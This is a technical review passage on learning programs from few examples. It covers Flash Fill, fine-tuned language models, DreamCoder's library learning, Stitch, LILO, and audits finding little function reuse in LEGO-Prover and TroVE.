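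The system solved 819 of 886 public test tasks, compared with 575 for the team's own reimplementation of Flash Fill. On the tasks it solved, it needed an average of 1.53 examples and 0.23 seconds. The example count is somewhat optimistic, because a program that knew all the right answers supplied a failing row each time, while a real spreadsheet user has to notice that row. Removing the order of precedence raised the averages to 1.59 examples and 0.36 seconds, so most of the gain over Flash Fill must have come from the larger language and the cuts that made it searchable.

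These results depend heavily on how people design the language, which determines which tasks are possible, and the ranking, which determines whether one example is enough. *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*, a paper from Microsoft Research, says that the ranking rules of commercial systems often take "years of engineering effort" and may not suit a new domain or even a different group of users. Flash Fill is strong evidence that a few examples per task can be enough in practice, but it does not show that a learner can do without a carefully engineered language.

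### Language models take over the task

A language model can write programs in Python, so nobody has to design a special language first. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested this on lists, simple drawings and text editing. For text editing, they used 100 problems from PROSE, a difficult public collection from Microsoft. Each problem had up to ten examples, plus at least one held back for testing. Models with only general training did poorly.

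Li and Ellis then fine-tuned open DeepSeek models, training them further for this task. They started with 40 solved problems and used a language model to generate about 10,000 similar ones, each with a Python function and some inputs. They ran each function on its inputs to get the correct outputs, then trained the models to produce the function from the inputs and outputs. To solve a new problem, a fine-tuned model generated many programs. The system discarded those that contradicted the examples and picked one of the rest at random.

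The larger tuned model, with 33 billion parameters, solved 82% of the problems, while Flash Fill in Excel solved 33%. The model wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, so for about 6% the system had a correct program but picked a wrong one. FlashFill++ finds a correct program for nearly all of the PROSE problems. The hand-built system was still ahead at finding a correct program, the only measure available for both, though its designers built it for this kind of work.

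Performance dropped on less familiar problems. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 76% when its 40 starting problems came from PROSE and 59% when they came from an easier collection. Li and Ellis recovered about ten percentage points by having the model attempt the new problems and adding its successful programs to the training data. But for text editing, they used all the test cases to decide which attempts had succeeded, so a user with only a few examples could expect a smaller gain.

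The tuned model could handle a wider range of problems. For example, it could turn "NY" into "New York" by writing out a table of states, which cutting and joining text could not do. But its first attempt was almost never right, and a typical problem took tens or hundreds of attempts and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Li and Ellis judged this impractical for most people with a small job to do on a laptop.

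| System | Examples per task | Prepared beforehand | Time per task | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Fill prototype (2011) | 10 at most | Hand-made language and ranking | Under 0.1 seconds | No |
| With learned ranking (2015) | 1.48 on average | The same language, 52 training tasks | About 0.02 seconds more | No |
| FlashFill++ | 1.53 on average | Over 40 operators, cuts and an order of precedence | 0.23 seconds | Opinions on readability; no test of reuse |
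| Tuned model of Li and Ellis | Up to 10 | General training, 40 solved problems, 10,000 invented ones | A few minutes | No |

The times come from different machines, but the gap between a fraction of a second and several minutes is too large for that to matter. For FlashFill++, programmers said which pieces of code they found more readable, but did not have to predict what the code would do or repair it. Unlike DreamCoder when it learned to edit text, none of these systems saved functions from one task for use in another.

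By 2025, general models no longer needed the extra training to compete with some hand-built systems. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked models to write functions that reorganise whole tables. GPT-4o averaged 79.7% on its first attempt, compared with 57.1% for Foofah and 47.3% for Microsoft's PROSE system. Each hand-built system did well on its own collection of tasks and worse on the other's. The scores give partial credit for each correct cell, and the prompt included the test inputs, so they are not success rates in the earlier sense. GPT-4o still often failed when the example was ambiguous, even where an engineer might have understood what the user meant.

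In a spreadsheet, it is reasonable for a system to use the test inputs, because the rest of the column is already there. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose between programs. One of its tasks turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that copies the last word before the bracket fits this example, but turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: Jersey". A language model writes many programs, and the system keeps those that fit the example and runs them on the remaining rows. It then picks a row where their outputs differ, has a second model judge which output is right, and discards the programs that gave a different one. It repeats this until the remaining programs all give the same outputs.

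This resembles the question-asking procedure of Chan and Cotterell, except that the second model answers the questions instead of the user. It can use the fact that New Jersey is a state, so the user may need to give only one example. But its answers are guesses, and a wrong one can eliminate the correct program. Lee and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 196% across four benchmarks, one of them text editing.

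The newest models tested in these two studies, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail at ordinary spreadsheet work.

### When one rule explains what two rules produced

A high score can also exaggerate what a model has learned. Even when a test's examples were generated by a two-step program, a one-step program may fit them all, so a model could reproduce them without having discovered both steps. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) describes a way to check whether a simpler program fits before anyone runs a model.

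Du uses a very small language in which a program is a list of one to five replacement rules, applied in order. In one case, the first rule replaces "ex" with "azw" and the second replaces "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then "dzazy". The strings in the other four examples stay unchanged. A single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" also fits all five examples.

Du's program can find every such shortcut. If a single rule changes an example, the text it looks for must occur in one of the inputs, and the text it inserts, if any, must occur in one of the outputs. The program tries every combination of these texts up to the permitted length of three letters. If none works, the task needs at least two rules, and two are enough because the original pair solves it.

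Du built 120 pairs of tasks this way. The tasks in each pair share five examples and differ in the sixth. In the example above, one version adds "iiiexa" → "iiiazy", which also fits the shortcut, and the other adds "wbawex" → "wbayzw", which rules it out. The two added examples match in length and in the amount of text that changes. Du then tested each returned program on two inputs that appear in neither version, one of which the shortcut always gets wrong.

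| Learner | Fitted all six examples, one rule enough | Fitted all six, two rules needed | Right on both new inputs, one rule enough | Right on both, two rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67 of 120 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 of 120 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 5 of 120 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conventional search, shortest programs first | 120 of 120 | 95 | 0 | 87 |

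The conventional search fitted every task in the first column but never found the second rule, so it would have scored 100% if those tasks had been used to test two-step induction. Qwen3-8B would have scored 56% on the tasks with a shortcut and 10% on those without. In 60 of its 67 successes on the tasks with a shortcut, its pattern of right and wrong answers on the extra test inputs matched the shortcut's.

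How often this happens depends on the examples. Du also checked an archive of 1,008 existing tasks and found a one-rule solution for only 23 of those generated by two or three rules, or 2.3% of the archive. That figure counts only the most extreme shortcuts. For 759 tasks generated by three to five rules, the check ruled out a one-rule solution but not a two-rule one. Shortcuts were much more common among the candidates for the new tasks. Of those with the right kind of rule pair, at least 458 had a one-rule solution for their five shared examples, and 1,404 had none. In nearly all the sets that Du kept, only one of the five examples changed at all, which makes it easier for a simpler explanation to fit.

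The replacement example also carries different information, so the drop from 67 to 12 can't be attributed to the difficulty of a second rule alone. The models were small and limited to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) for their reasoning and answer. Halfway to that limit, Qwen3-8B had solved only 31 of the tasks with a shortcut and 2 of those without, so it might have solved more with a higher limit. Even when the examples required two rules, the programs from Qwen and Olmo were right on only 2% to 6% of new inputs that triggered both rules, counting a missing program as wrong.

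## DreamCoder, a system that builds its own library

Flash Fill's engineers decided in advance which building blocks a spreadsheet user would need. DreamCoder starts with a small, fairly general set and adds its own functions as it solves a collection of tasks. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions will be useful for a new task.

In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Ellis and colleagues set out three conditions for the collection of tasks: some problems must be solvable by very small programs in the starting language, others must need larger programs, and the same functions must be useful across the whole range. A collection of easy list problems and hard graph problems would not work, because the functions DreamCoder learned from the lists would not help with the graphs.

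### One cycle of learning

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, one "waking" and two "sleeping". In Ellis and colleagues' equations for these phases, *x* is a task from the training set *X*, ρ is a program, and *L* is the library. *Q*(ρ | *x*) is the network's estimate of the probability that ρ is the solution to *x*.

In the waking phase, the system looks for the best program for each task:

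$$\rho_x = \underset{\rho\,:\;Q(\rho\mid x)\ \text{is large}}{\arg\max}\; P(x\mid\rho)\,P(\rho\mid L)$$

This is Bayes' rule again, but the prior now depends on the library, because a program that calls a library function is shorter than one that writes the function out in full. DreamCoder takes a random batch of training tasks. For each task, it tries programs from the most to the least probable according to the network until time runs out, and keeps up to five that succeed.

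The first sleeping phase, called abstraction, leaves the solutions alone and changes the library:

$$L = \underset{L}{\arg\max}\; P(L)\prod_{x\in X}\;\max_{\rho\ \text{a refactoring of}\ \rho_x} P(x\mid\rho)\,P(\rho\mid L)$$

A *refactoring* is a rewritten program that does the same thing as the original. *P*(*L*) is higher for smaller libraries, so a new function has to shorten the solutions by more than its own definition adds to the library. The system keeps adding the function that improves the total most, and stops when none improves it.

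The second sleeping phase, dreaming, trains the network:

$$\text{train } Q(\rho\mid x)\approx P(\rho\mid x,L),\qquad x\sim X\ \text{(replay)}\ \ \text{or}\ \ x\sim L\ \text{(fantasy)}$$

One or two hundred tasks are too few to train a large network, so DreamCoder generates more. It assembles random programs from the library, runs them on inputs taken from the training tasks, and treats the results as new tasks. The network trains half on these "fantasies" and half on solutions from the waking phase.

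For each invented task, the network learns to predict the most probable program that solves it, which may be simpler than the random program that produced it. This teaches the network to avoid needlessly long ways of writing the same thing, such as *x* + 0 or *x* + 0 + 0 instead of *x*. In a small test on addition, a network with a more conventional design and training goal wrote programs that added zero 37.4% of the time. A network that had the new goal, and whose predictions accounted for where each function would go in the program, did so 2.5% of the time.

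The library reduces the search by making solutions shorter, and the network reduces it by narrowing the choices at each step. Suppose a language has 20 functions and a task needs a program of 12 steps. There are about 4 quadrillion programs of that length. If the library adds another 20 functions and the solution shrinks to five steps, there are about 100 million. If the network then narrows the 40 choices at each step to five good ones, 3,125 programs remain.

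### From two list programs to "map"

One function that DreamCoder can discover for itself is "map", which applies some other function to every member of a list. Its starting point is a pair of solved tasks, one that doubles every number (1 2 3 becomes 2 4 6) and one that subtracts one from every number (1 2 3 becomes 0 1 2). In plain words, the two solutions are:

```
double(list)    =  if the list is empty, return an empty list;
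                   otherwise return (first + first), then double(rest)

decrement(list) =  if the list is empty, return an empty list;
                   otherwise return (first − 1), then decrement(rest)
```

The two programs differ only where one has "first + first" and the other has "first − 1". A search for identical pieces of code would not isolate what they share, because the differing parts use "first", which has a meaning only inside the program that is working through the list. DreamCoder therefore has to rewrite each part as a small function, "take *z* and return *z* + *z*" or "take *z* and return *z* − 1", and apply that function to "first". The programs are then identical except for the small function, and the code they share, with a gap for that function, is map.

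Finding the right refactoring is hard because each program has about 10¹⁴ of them, even with a limit on the number of rewriting steps. Listing them would take centuries. DreamCoder stores them in a structure with about a million nodes, which it can compute in minutes. Like Flash Fill's graph of consistent programs, this structure stores a part shared by several alternatives only once.

A rough count of symbols shows why map is worth keeping. In DreamCoder's own notation, the original solutions have 17 and 16 symbols, or 33 in total. Defining map takes 17 symbols, but each solution then needs only 6, which brings the total down to 29. For the doubling task alone, adding map would have raised the total from 17 symbols to 23. Each further task of this kind saves about ten more. A function thus gets into the library because it is useful for several training tasks, and a different set of tasks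 would produce a different library.

Learned functions can also build on earlier ones. In the main list experiment, where map was among the starting functions, DreamCoder learned to sort lists in steps. It first learned "filter", which keeps the members of a list that pass a test. It used filter to find the largest number in a list, then used that function to find the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. The sorting program makes 5 function calls, and after six rounds of learning, DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes of search. Written in the starting language, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

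Sorting was one of the 109 training tasks, so this is an example of learning in stages and not evidence of performance on held-out tasks. The intermediate functions also depended on the other 108 tasks. If none of those had led the system to learn functions for filtering a list or finding its largest number, it could not have found a program for sorting.

### Results across the domains

| Domain | Data for each task | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Result after learning |
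|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 15 input-output pairs | 109 | 109 | Best of the systems compared |
| Text editing | Input-output pairs | 128 | 108 | 79.6% solved within 10 minutes |
| Text patterns | 5 strings | 128 | 128 | Scored by the probability given to new strings |
| Drawings | One image | 80 | 80 | Nearly 100% solved |
| Block towers | One image and the blocks' positions | About half of 107 | The rest | Nearly 100% solved |
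| Physical laws | Numbers that obey the law | 60 | None reported | 93% of training tasks solved |
| Basic list programs | Input-output pairs | 20 | None reported | All training tasks solved |

The list tasks had 15 examples each, more than the "five to ten" in the general claim. Some of the held-out tasks also required no learning. There were originally 109 test problems, but for the 2021 version Ellis and colleagues removed 31 that a plain search in the starting language could solve within ten minutes.

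Text editing gives the clearest comparison of DreamCoder before and after learning. The system trained on automatically generated tasks and was tested on problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of the problems within ten minutes, taking 235 seconds on average. After learning, it solved 79.6%, taking 40 seconds on average. The starting programming language was the same both times, so the improvement comes from the learned library and network.

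The best general-purpose system in the competition, CVC4, solved 82.4% of the 108 problems with an hour and eight processors per problem. DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same conditions, a difference of two problems, which is best regarded as a tie. This is impressive because the competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, while DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned from other tasks. But DreamCoder did not surpass systems built specifically for text, including Flash Fill, which were already solving practically all of the competition's newest text problems.

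For text patterns, DreamCoder was given five strings from a column of a real data file and had to write a program that generates similar ones. From prices such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60, it inferred a pattern that also produces $2.40 and $3.30, without having been told anything about money. From -00:16:05.9 and similar strings, it produced -00:93:53.2. The punctuation is right, but if the middle number stands for minutes, it should not exceed 59. Neither the five strings nor the library contained that limit, which a person would know from experience with clocks.

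In the drawing domain, where programs control a pen, DreamCoder learned functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre. In the tower domain, where programs control a simulated hand that places blocks, it learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. A single image was enough to specify each task, but an image of a drawing contains far more information than one input-output pair from a list task, so the number of examples is not directly comparable between these domains.

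### Which parts matter

To measure each part's contribution, Ellis and colleagues ran versions of DreamCoder without library learning and without the network. They also tried a version that stored whole solutions as library functions, an earlier method that compresses programs without refactoring them, a neural program writer trained on the starting language, and a plain search that had 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs.

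The 2020 paper reports that the full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. The 2021 version makes the weaker claim that it always solved at least as many as the best alternative. The gap was largest for drawings and towers, where neither of the two reduced versions ever solved more than 60% of the tasks. After training, the full system found solutions in a median time of 15 seconds and a mean of 54.

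The comparison with stored solutions suggests that the compression helped, but it does not show how often solutions to held-out tasks used functions learned from other tasks.

Ellis and colleagues also measured the libraries' depth, meaning how many layers of functions are built on other learned functions. Depth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of tasks solved, stronger than the correlation for the number of functions in the library. This suggests that depth helps, but the data points are successive rounds of the same training runs. Both depth and success tend to rise during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if depth had no effect. Versions of the system with a part removed provide better evidence. For instance, runs with the network end up with deeper libraries than runs without it, and the network also helps when libraries of the same depth are compared.

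### Physical laws and the beginnings of Lisp

DreamCoder's most eye-catching result is that it rediscovered laws of physics. Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American school physics and medical-school entrance exams, and generated numerical data from each. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general sequence functions, such as map. After eight cycles, it had found programs for 93% of the laws. Along the way, it learned to add vectors, compute their lengths and take their inner products (the sum of the products of matching entries). It also learned a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

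Nobody had given the system any functions for vectors, so this is good evidence that compression can recover concepts that a set of formulas shares. It is much weaker evidence about scientific discovery, because the data came from the equations and obeyed them exactly. Deciding what to measure was also a good deal of the historical work, but each task already contained the right quantities, so DreamCoder did not have to work out that mass matters to gravitation and colour does not.

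The choice of laws helped too. They came from a revision sheet of formulas that physicists have spent centuries simplifying, and many use the same vector operations because people found those operations useful. The choice of units also made some laws more alike. Ellis and colleagues expressed physical constants in Planck units, in which the gravitational constant is 1 and, by the usual convention, so is the electrostatic constant. The strength of the gravitational or electrostatic force is then a product of two numbers divided by the square of a distance, so a system that has learned one law has nearly learned the other.

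The reported 93% is also for the laws the system trained on. A harder test would be to train it on mechanics and then check whether its library made the laws of electromagnetism easier to find, with a few irrelevant quantities mixed into the data.

In the second experiment of this kind, DreamCoder started with even less. It had only a handful of the operations in the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, such as taking the first item from a list, plus a general way for a program to call itself. It solved all 20 of the exercises it was given, which were of the sort found in introductory programming courses. In the process it reinvented "fold", which combines the members of a list into one result, and "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value. It used these to define map, filter, the length of a list and other standard functions. Computer scientists had already identified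 fold and unfold as the two basic operations from which the others follow.

This took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year on a single one, for 20 beginners' exercises. Ellis and colleagues think learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and that future systems should start with richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

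### What people still had to supply

DreamCoder used the same algorithm in all its domains, but different starting languages. For lists, Ellis and colleagues provided 20 functions and constants, including tests for whether a number is prime or a perfect square, which suggests they had some idea of the tasks to come. The text-editing language added characters and pieces of text, and the drawing language had loops, angles and a pen. The network's design also varied, with an image-processing network for drawings. DreamCoder learned a separate library for each domain.

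Other researchers who adapted DreamCoder to a new kind of problem had to repeat some of this work. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes a new language and network for adapting DreamCoder to ARC, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. So the system reduced the engineering needed per domain and shifted part of it from writing functions to choosing tasks, but did not eliminate it.

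DreamCoder can have trouble with measurements that vary continuously. *shapeCoder supplemental*, which accompanies a rival system for describing shapes, reports a test on scenes of one to three rectangles. The same two numbers determined both the size and the position of each rectangle. After 24 hours with 100 such scenes, DreamCoder had not found the rule and had solved about half of the tasks. It ran on a single workstation, though, whereas Ellis and colleagues typically trained it for about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The test also suited the rival system, which explicitly checks for this type of relationship.

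DreamCoder's median time per solution is 15 seconds, but training it takes a day on 20 to 100 processors. That is between three weeks and more than three months of work for one processor, and each new domain requires training again.

Ellis and colleagues found functions in the libraries that they could interpret, such as those for polygons and arches, but they did not test whether other people could predict what the programs would do or repair them. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LILO* that reading a DreamCoder library can require knowledge of both the domain and lambda calculus, the mathematical notation in which the system writes its programs.

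### Faster abstraction

The search through refactorings was one of the slowest parts of DreamCoder, and it became unmanageable with longer programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced it with a method called Stitch, which builds the new function directly. Their example uses programs that contain these three expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
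- 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*)
- 3 + *x* × (2 + 1)

The function worth extracting is "3 + *a* × *b*". Stitch starts with an unspecified function and fills it in piece by piece. At one point it has "3 + something", which matches four places: the three whole expressions and the "3 + *x*" inside the second. Filling in more detail can't add matches, and no function can save more at a given place than the size of the expression there. The three whole expressions have seven symbols each and "3 + *x*" has three, so no function of the form "3 + something" can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it can skip all functions of this form.

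Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs saved from DreamCoder's training in five domains. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries compressed the programs about as well as DreamCoder's or better, except in some of the list runs.

The next comparison of Stitch and DreamCoder used larger collections of 250 programs each, for technical drawings and block buildings, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols. Stitch took less than 80 seconds on average for even the hardest collection. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with hours of computing time and 256 gigabytes of memory. The functions that Stitch learned from 80% of a collection shortened the other 20% by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6, nearly as much as they shortened the programs they came from. However, these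 tests involved shortening finished programs, which is easier than finding a program that solves a new problem.

Stitch is weak at finding functions like map, because it looks for matching code and does not do the rewriting that turned "first + first" into a function of its own. Bowers and colleagues got around this by applying one step of DreamCoder's rewriting and then running a version of Stitch on the result. In 51 minutes, this combination found fold, unfold, map, filter and a function for pairing up two lists. DreamCoder took more than two and a half days to find all five.

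### Adding a language model

With abstraction this fast, the waking search takes most of the remaining computing time. According to Grand and colleagues, much of that time goes on discovering basic ideas that any programmer already knows. A search for the five vowels, for instance, has 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, five-letter sequences to consider, but the word "vowel" appears many times in a language model's training data. Their system, LILO, first asks a language model for programs, then runs a DreamCoder-style search. It uses Stitch to extract functions from the solutions, and a language model gives each function a name and a short description.

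LILO also needs an English description of every task, such as an instruction to replace any vowel with an "s". The model that proposes programs receives this description, the library and some earlier solutions, but not the task's input-output pairs. This part of LILO therefore gets its information about what to do from language, and uses the examples only to check the proposed programs.

Grand and colleagues compared LILO, on harder versions of DreamCoder's domains, with a DreamCoder variant that could also use the descriptions. The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

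| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with descriptions | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model and library, functions unnamed | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model and library, functions named | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO, with everything | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

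LILO has the highest average in every column, but a language model with ordinary search and no library nearly matches it on text and scenes. The difference is sizeable only on drawings, where LILO's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

More surprisingly, the middle rows show that the language model did worse with a library of unnamed functions, with labels such as "fn_42", than with no library. Grand and colleagues suspect that the labels made the earlier solutions harder for the model to understand. Names helped with text and scenes, but the model still did no better than it had without a library. Some of the names were also poor. Two functions that draw polygons were named after the loop inside them rather than the shape, and one description said that a length doubled when it stayed constant.

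The library helped conventional search more than it helped the language model. When Grand and colleagues removed the language model and the descriptions and searched with only the finished library, they solved 64% of the text tasks, 93% of the scene tasks and 41% of the drawings, compared with 22%, 29% and 1% using the starting language alone. Bigger parts clearly help a search that has to build every program from parts, while a model already trained on large amounts of code benefits less from them.

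The language model did reduce the computing needed. Grand and colleagues estimate that one round of its proposals cost as much as 48 processor-hours of DreamCoder's search, and they found that using the model took less time overall.

### How people compare

DreamCoder's experiments compared programs with other programs. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) compared several program learners with people, using 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. They analysed data from 389 participants, most of whom had never programmed. Eleven times for each rule, a participant saw a list, typed a predicted output and then saw the right answer, so the last prediction came after ten examples.

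People gave the right output 52% of the time on average, from 4% for the hardest rule to 87% for the easiest. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half of the learners stopped making mistakes within eight trials. The examples were unusually helpful because the researchers generated a million random sets for each rule and chose the one that scored best for variety and relevance.

Rule and colleagues' system, MPL, searches for *metaprograms*, which are programs that revise other programs. One of the rules to be learned repeats every number, so that 1 3 9 7 becomes 1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7. A normal search would try programs until one happened to do this. MPL can begin by storing the example itself as a program that works only for that list. A second operation breaks that program into steps: for 1 3 9 7, write 1 1 and then deal with 3 9 7; for 3 9 7, write 3 3 and then deal with 9 7. A third operation lines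 up these steps, keeps what they have in common and replaces what differs with a variable, which gives the general rule "write the first number twice, then deal with the rest". Three operations are enough because the structure of the rule is already visible in the example.

The other learners included Fleet, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements; DreamCoder's search procedure, without its library or network; Metagol, a logic-based system; RobustFill, a neural program writer; and Codex, an early language model for code. With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and Fleet matched typical human performance. DreamCoder's search took more than a million steps per trial and Metagol more than a billion, but neither scored above the 25th percentile of human performance. RobustFill did no better, and Codex scored at about the 25th percentile.

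MPL's advantage was clearest when the search had to be short. With 5,000 steps per trial, it still mastered at least 84% as many rules as before, while Fleet's performance fell sharply. Even with 20 steps, MPL stayed within the range of human performance. Short searches matter for a theory of human learning because people's median response time was under 15 seconds. At one or two ideas per second, a person could consider only 30 to 60 in half a minute.

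This comparison did not test the complete DreamCoder, because each learner had to start with the same small language and no library built from earlier list tasks. It also favors MPL, because Rule and colleagues designed MPL's operations by hand and chose mostly rules on which such operations could help. MPL found the right kind of program in 97% of its runs on rules that need no recursion, but in only 34% on rules that do. It made no correct predictions for 12 rules, including reversing a list, adding up its members and finding the largest, all of which people got right well over half the time.

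## Whether learned functions are used again

The DreamCoder experiments left open how often a solution calls a function learned from a different task. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (*Library Learning Doesn't*, 2024) counted such cases in two newer systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found almost none. In both systems, a language model writes the reusable pieces and decides when to use them. The tasks are problems stated in words or symbols rather than input-output pairs, so the results are evidence about reuse but not about how many examples a learner needs.

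### How the two systems keep what they learn

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that writes proofs for Isabelle, software that checks every step of a formal proof. Each task is a theorem from school-level competition mathematics, with an informal proof in English. The system breaks the informal proof into steps and proposes lemmas, which are intermediate theorems that might help. A separate model converts each proposal into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the system retrieves the lemmas in its library with the most similar numbers. The language model then writes the formal proof with four or six of the retrieved lemmas in its prompt. Lemmas that pass Isabelle's check go into the library, and the statements of those that fail go onto a list of requests.

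Meanwhile, an "evolver" rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general and tries to prove the requests. After 100 attempts per problem, the library held 22,532 lemmas and the system had proved 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier method. In a separate comparison, the growing library raised the success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%.

TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) uses a language model to answer questions by writing Python programs. It starts with an empty toolbox. For each question, the model writes five programs that use functions from the toolbox, five that create a new function, and five that do neither. TroVE runs all 15, discards those that crash, and chooses the most common answer, preferring the simplest program if there is a tie. If the chosen program came with a new function, TroVE adds that function to the toolbox, and it periodically deletes functions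 it has seldom used. The toolbox is small enough to fit in the prompt, so there is no retrieval step. On 3,201 competition questions from the MATH collection, TroVE scored 20%, against 12% for the same model without a toolbox.

### Three reuses in 3,201 questions

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the published logs from four runs of LEGO-Prover, looking at the final attempts on 495 solved problems. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, appeared in the prompt for the final solving step. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more than two.

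Counting lemmas by name alone raises the total to six, but lemmas with the same name can differ in content. In one case, the model received a lemma that expands (*a* + *b*)² for natural numbers and gave the same name to a different lemma, which multiplies out (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *c*) for real numbers.

TroVE's logs were not public, so the auditors ran it again. It learned 15 functions, all in three of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused two of them, both of which a language model can easily write from memory: a test for perfect squares, reused once, and a test for prime numbers, reused twice.

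The auditors then prevented reuse. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so nothing learned on one could help with another. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved one fewer problem than the original. For TroVE, they replaced the five programs that use the toolbox with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

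Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that LEGO-Prover beat its original baseline through self-correction, since the evolver keeps returning to lemmas that failed earlier, and that TroVE beat its own through majority voting. If four of the 15 programs give the right answer and no wrong answer comes up more than three times, the vote is correct even though most of the programs are wrong.

They caution against generalizing from this result. Twelve problems is a very small sample, and it gives a shared library fewer chances for reuse. More importantly, the datasets may contain little worth reusing. After looking through MATH by hand, they suspected that its questions are too diverse and that Python's standard libraries already contain what the questions share. A system that reuses nothing on these datasets might still reuse functions on problems with more in common.

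### Equal computing budgets

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave the plain model 15 attempts per question, the same number as TroVE. The plain model scored 24%. The originally reported figure was 12%, which is close to what it gets with a single attempt. TroVE scored 22%, or 25% after they fixed an error in how the code counted votes. They attribute TroVE's original lead to the extra attempts rather than to voting, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the plain model also needed a vote to choose among its 15 answers. With a perfect way of choosing, TroVE would have scored 44% and the plain model 43%. That is 19 points above the plain model's score and TroVE's corrected score, whereas the toolbox added only about one point.

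LEGO-Prover's advantage also disappeared once computing was taken into account. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks a model to translate the informal proof directly. Using price to approximate computing, the paper estimated that one LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini.

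| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The 2025 study also tested a more generous idea of reuse. A mathematician may adapt an old lemma instead of copying it, and the word-for-word count would miss that. The measure, called soft use, asks how much of a lemma survives in a solution. If a lemma has *N* words and *d* of them must be deleted or replaced before the rest appear in order in the solution, the surviving share is

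$$1-\frac{d}{N}$$

Extra words in between do not lower the score. A 20-word lemma that needs five changes scores 75%, and an exact copy scores 100%. Some overlap is inevitable because formal proofs share a lot of vocabulary, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also scored lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved, and unrelated lemmas written by people.

Retrieved lemmas survived in at least one solution more often than unretrieved ones, so the model was using what it received. But they were no more likely than unretrieved lemmas to survive in two or more solutions. The library seems to have supplied help tailored to single problems. For some problems, reuse was impossible because none of the lemmas retrieved for them were retrieved for any other problem.

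### Newer systems that do reuse

Si, one of the three auditors, later helped design a prover with a much smaller library. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alternates between waking and sleeping phases, an approach borrowed from DreamCoder. It attempts about 100 training theorems in a field of mathematics, groups the intermediate results by meaning, and prompts a language model for a general lemma that covers each group. It keeps the library below 100 lemmas by dropping the least used. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it proved 181 of 303 separate test theorems in number theory, inequalities and combinatorics, while Hilbert, a leading prover without a persistent library, proved 136. Zhang and colleagues also report proofs half as long and 48% fewer tokens. The two provers differ in more than their libraries, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to reuse.

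Direct counts of reuse are higher now too. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a library for writing software together with proofs that it is correct. Of 661 successful solutions, 117 explicitly call code from the library and 173 cite its theorems. For example, a function for finding the maximum of a list and two theorems about it came from a task about the largest number of people in a waiting room. A later task about covering intervals used all three. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on that later task without the library, but finished in 213 seconds with it.

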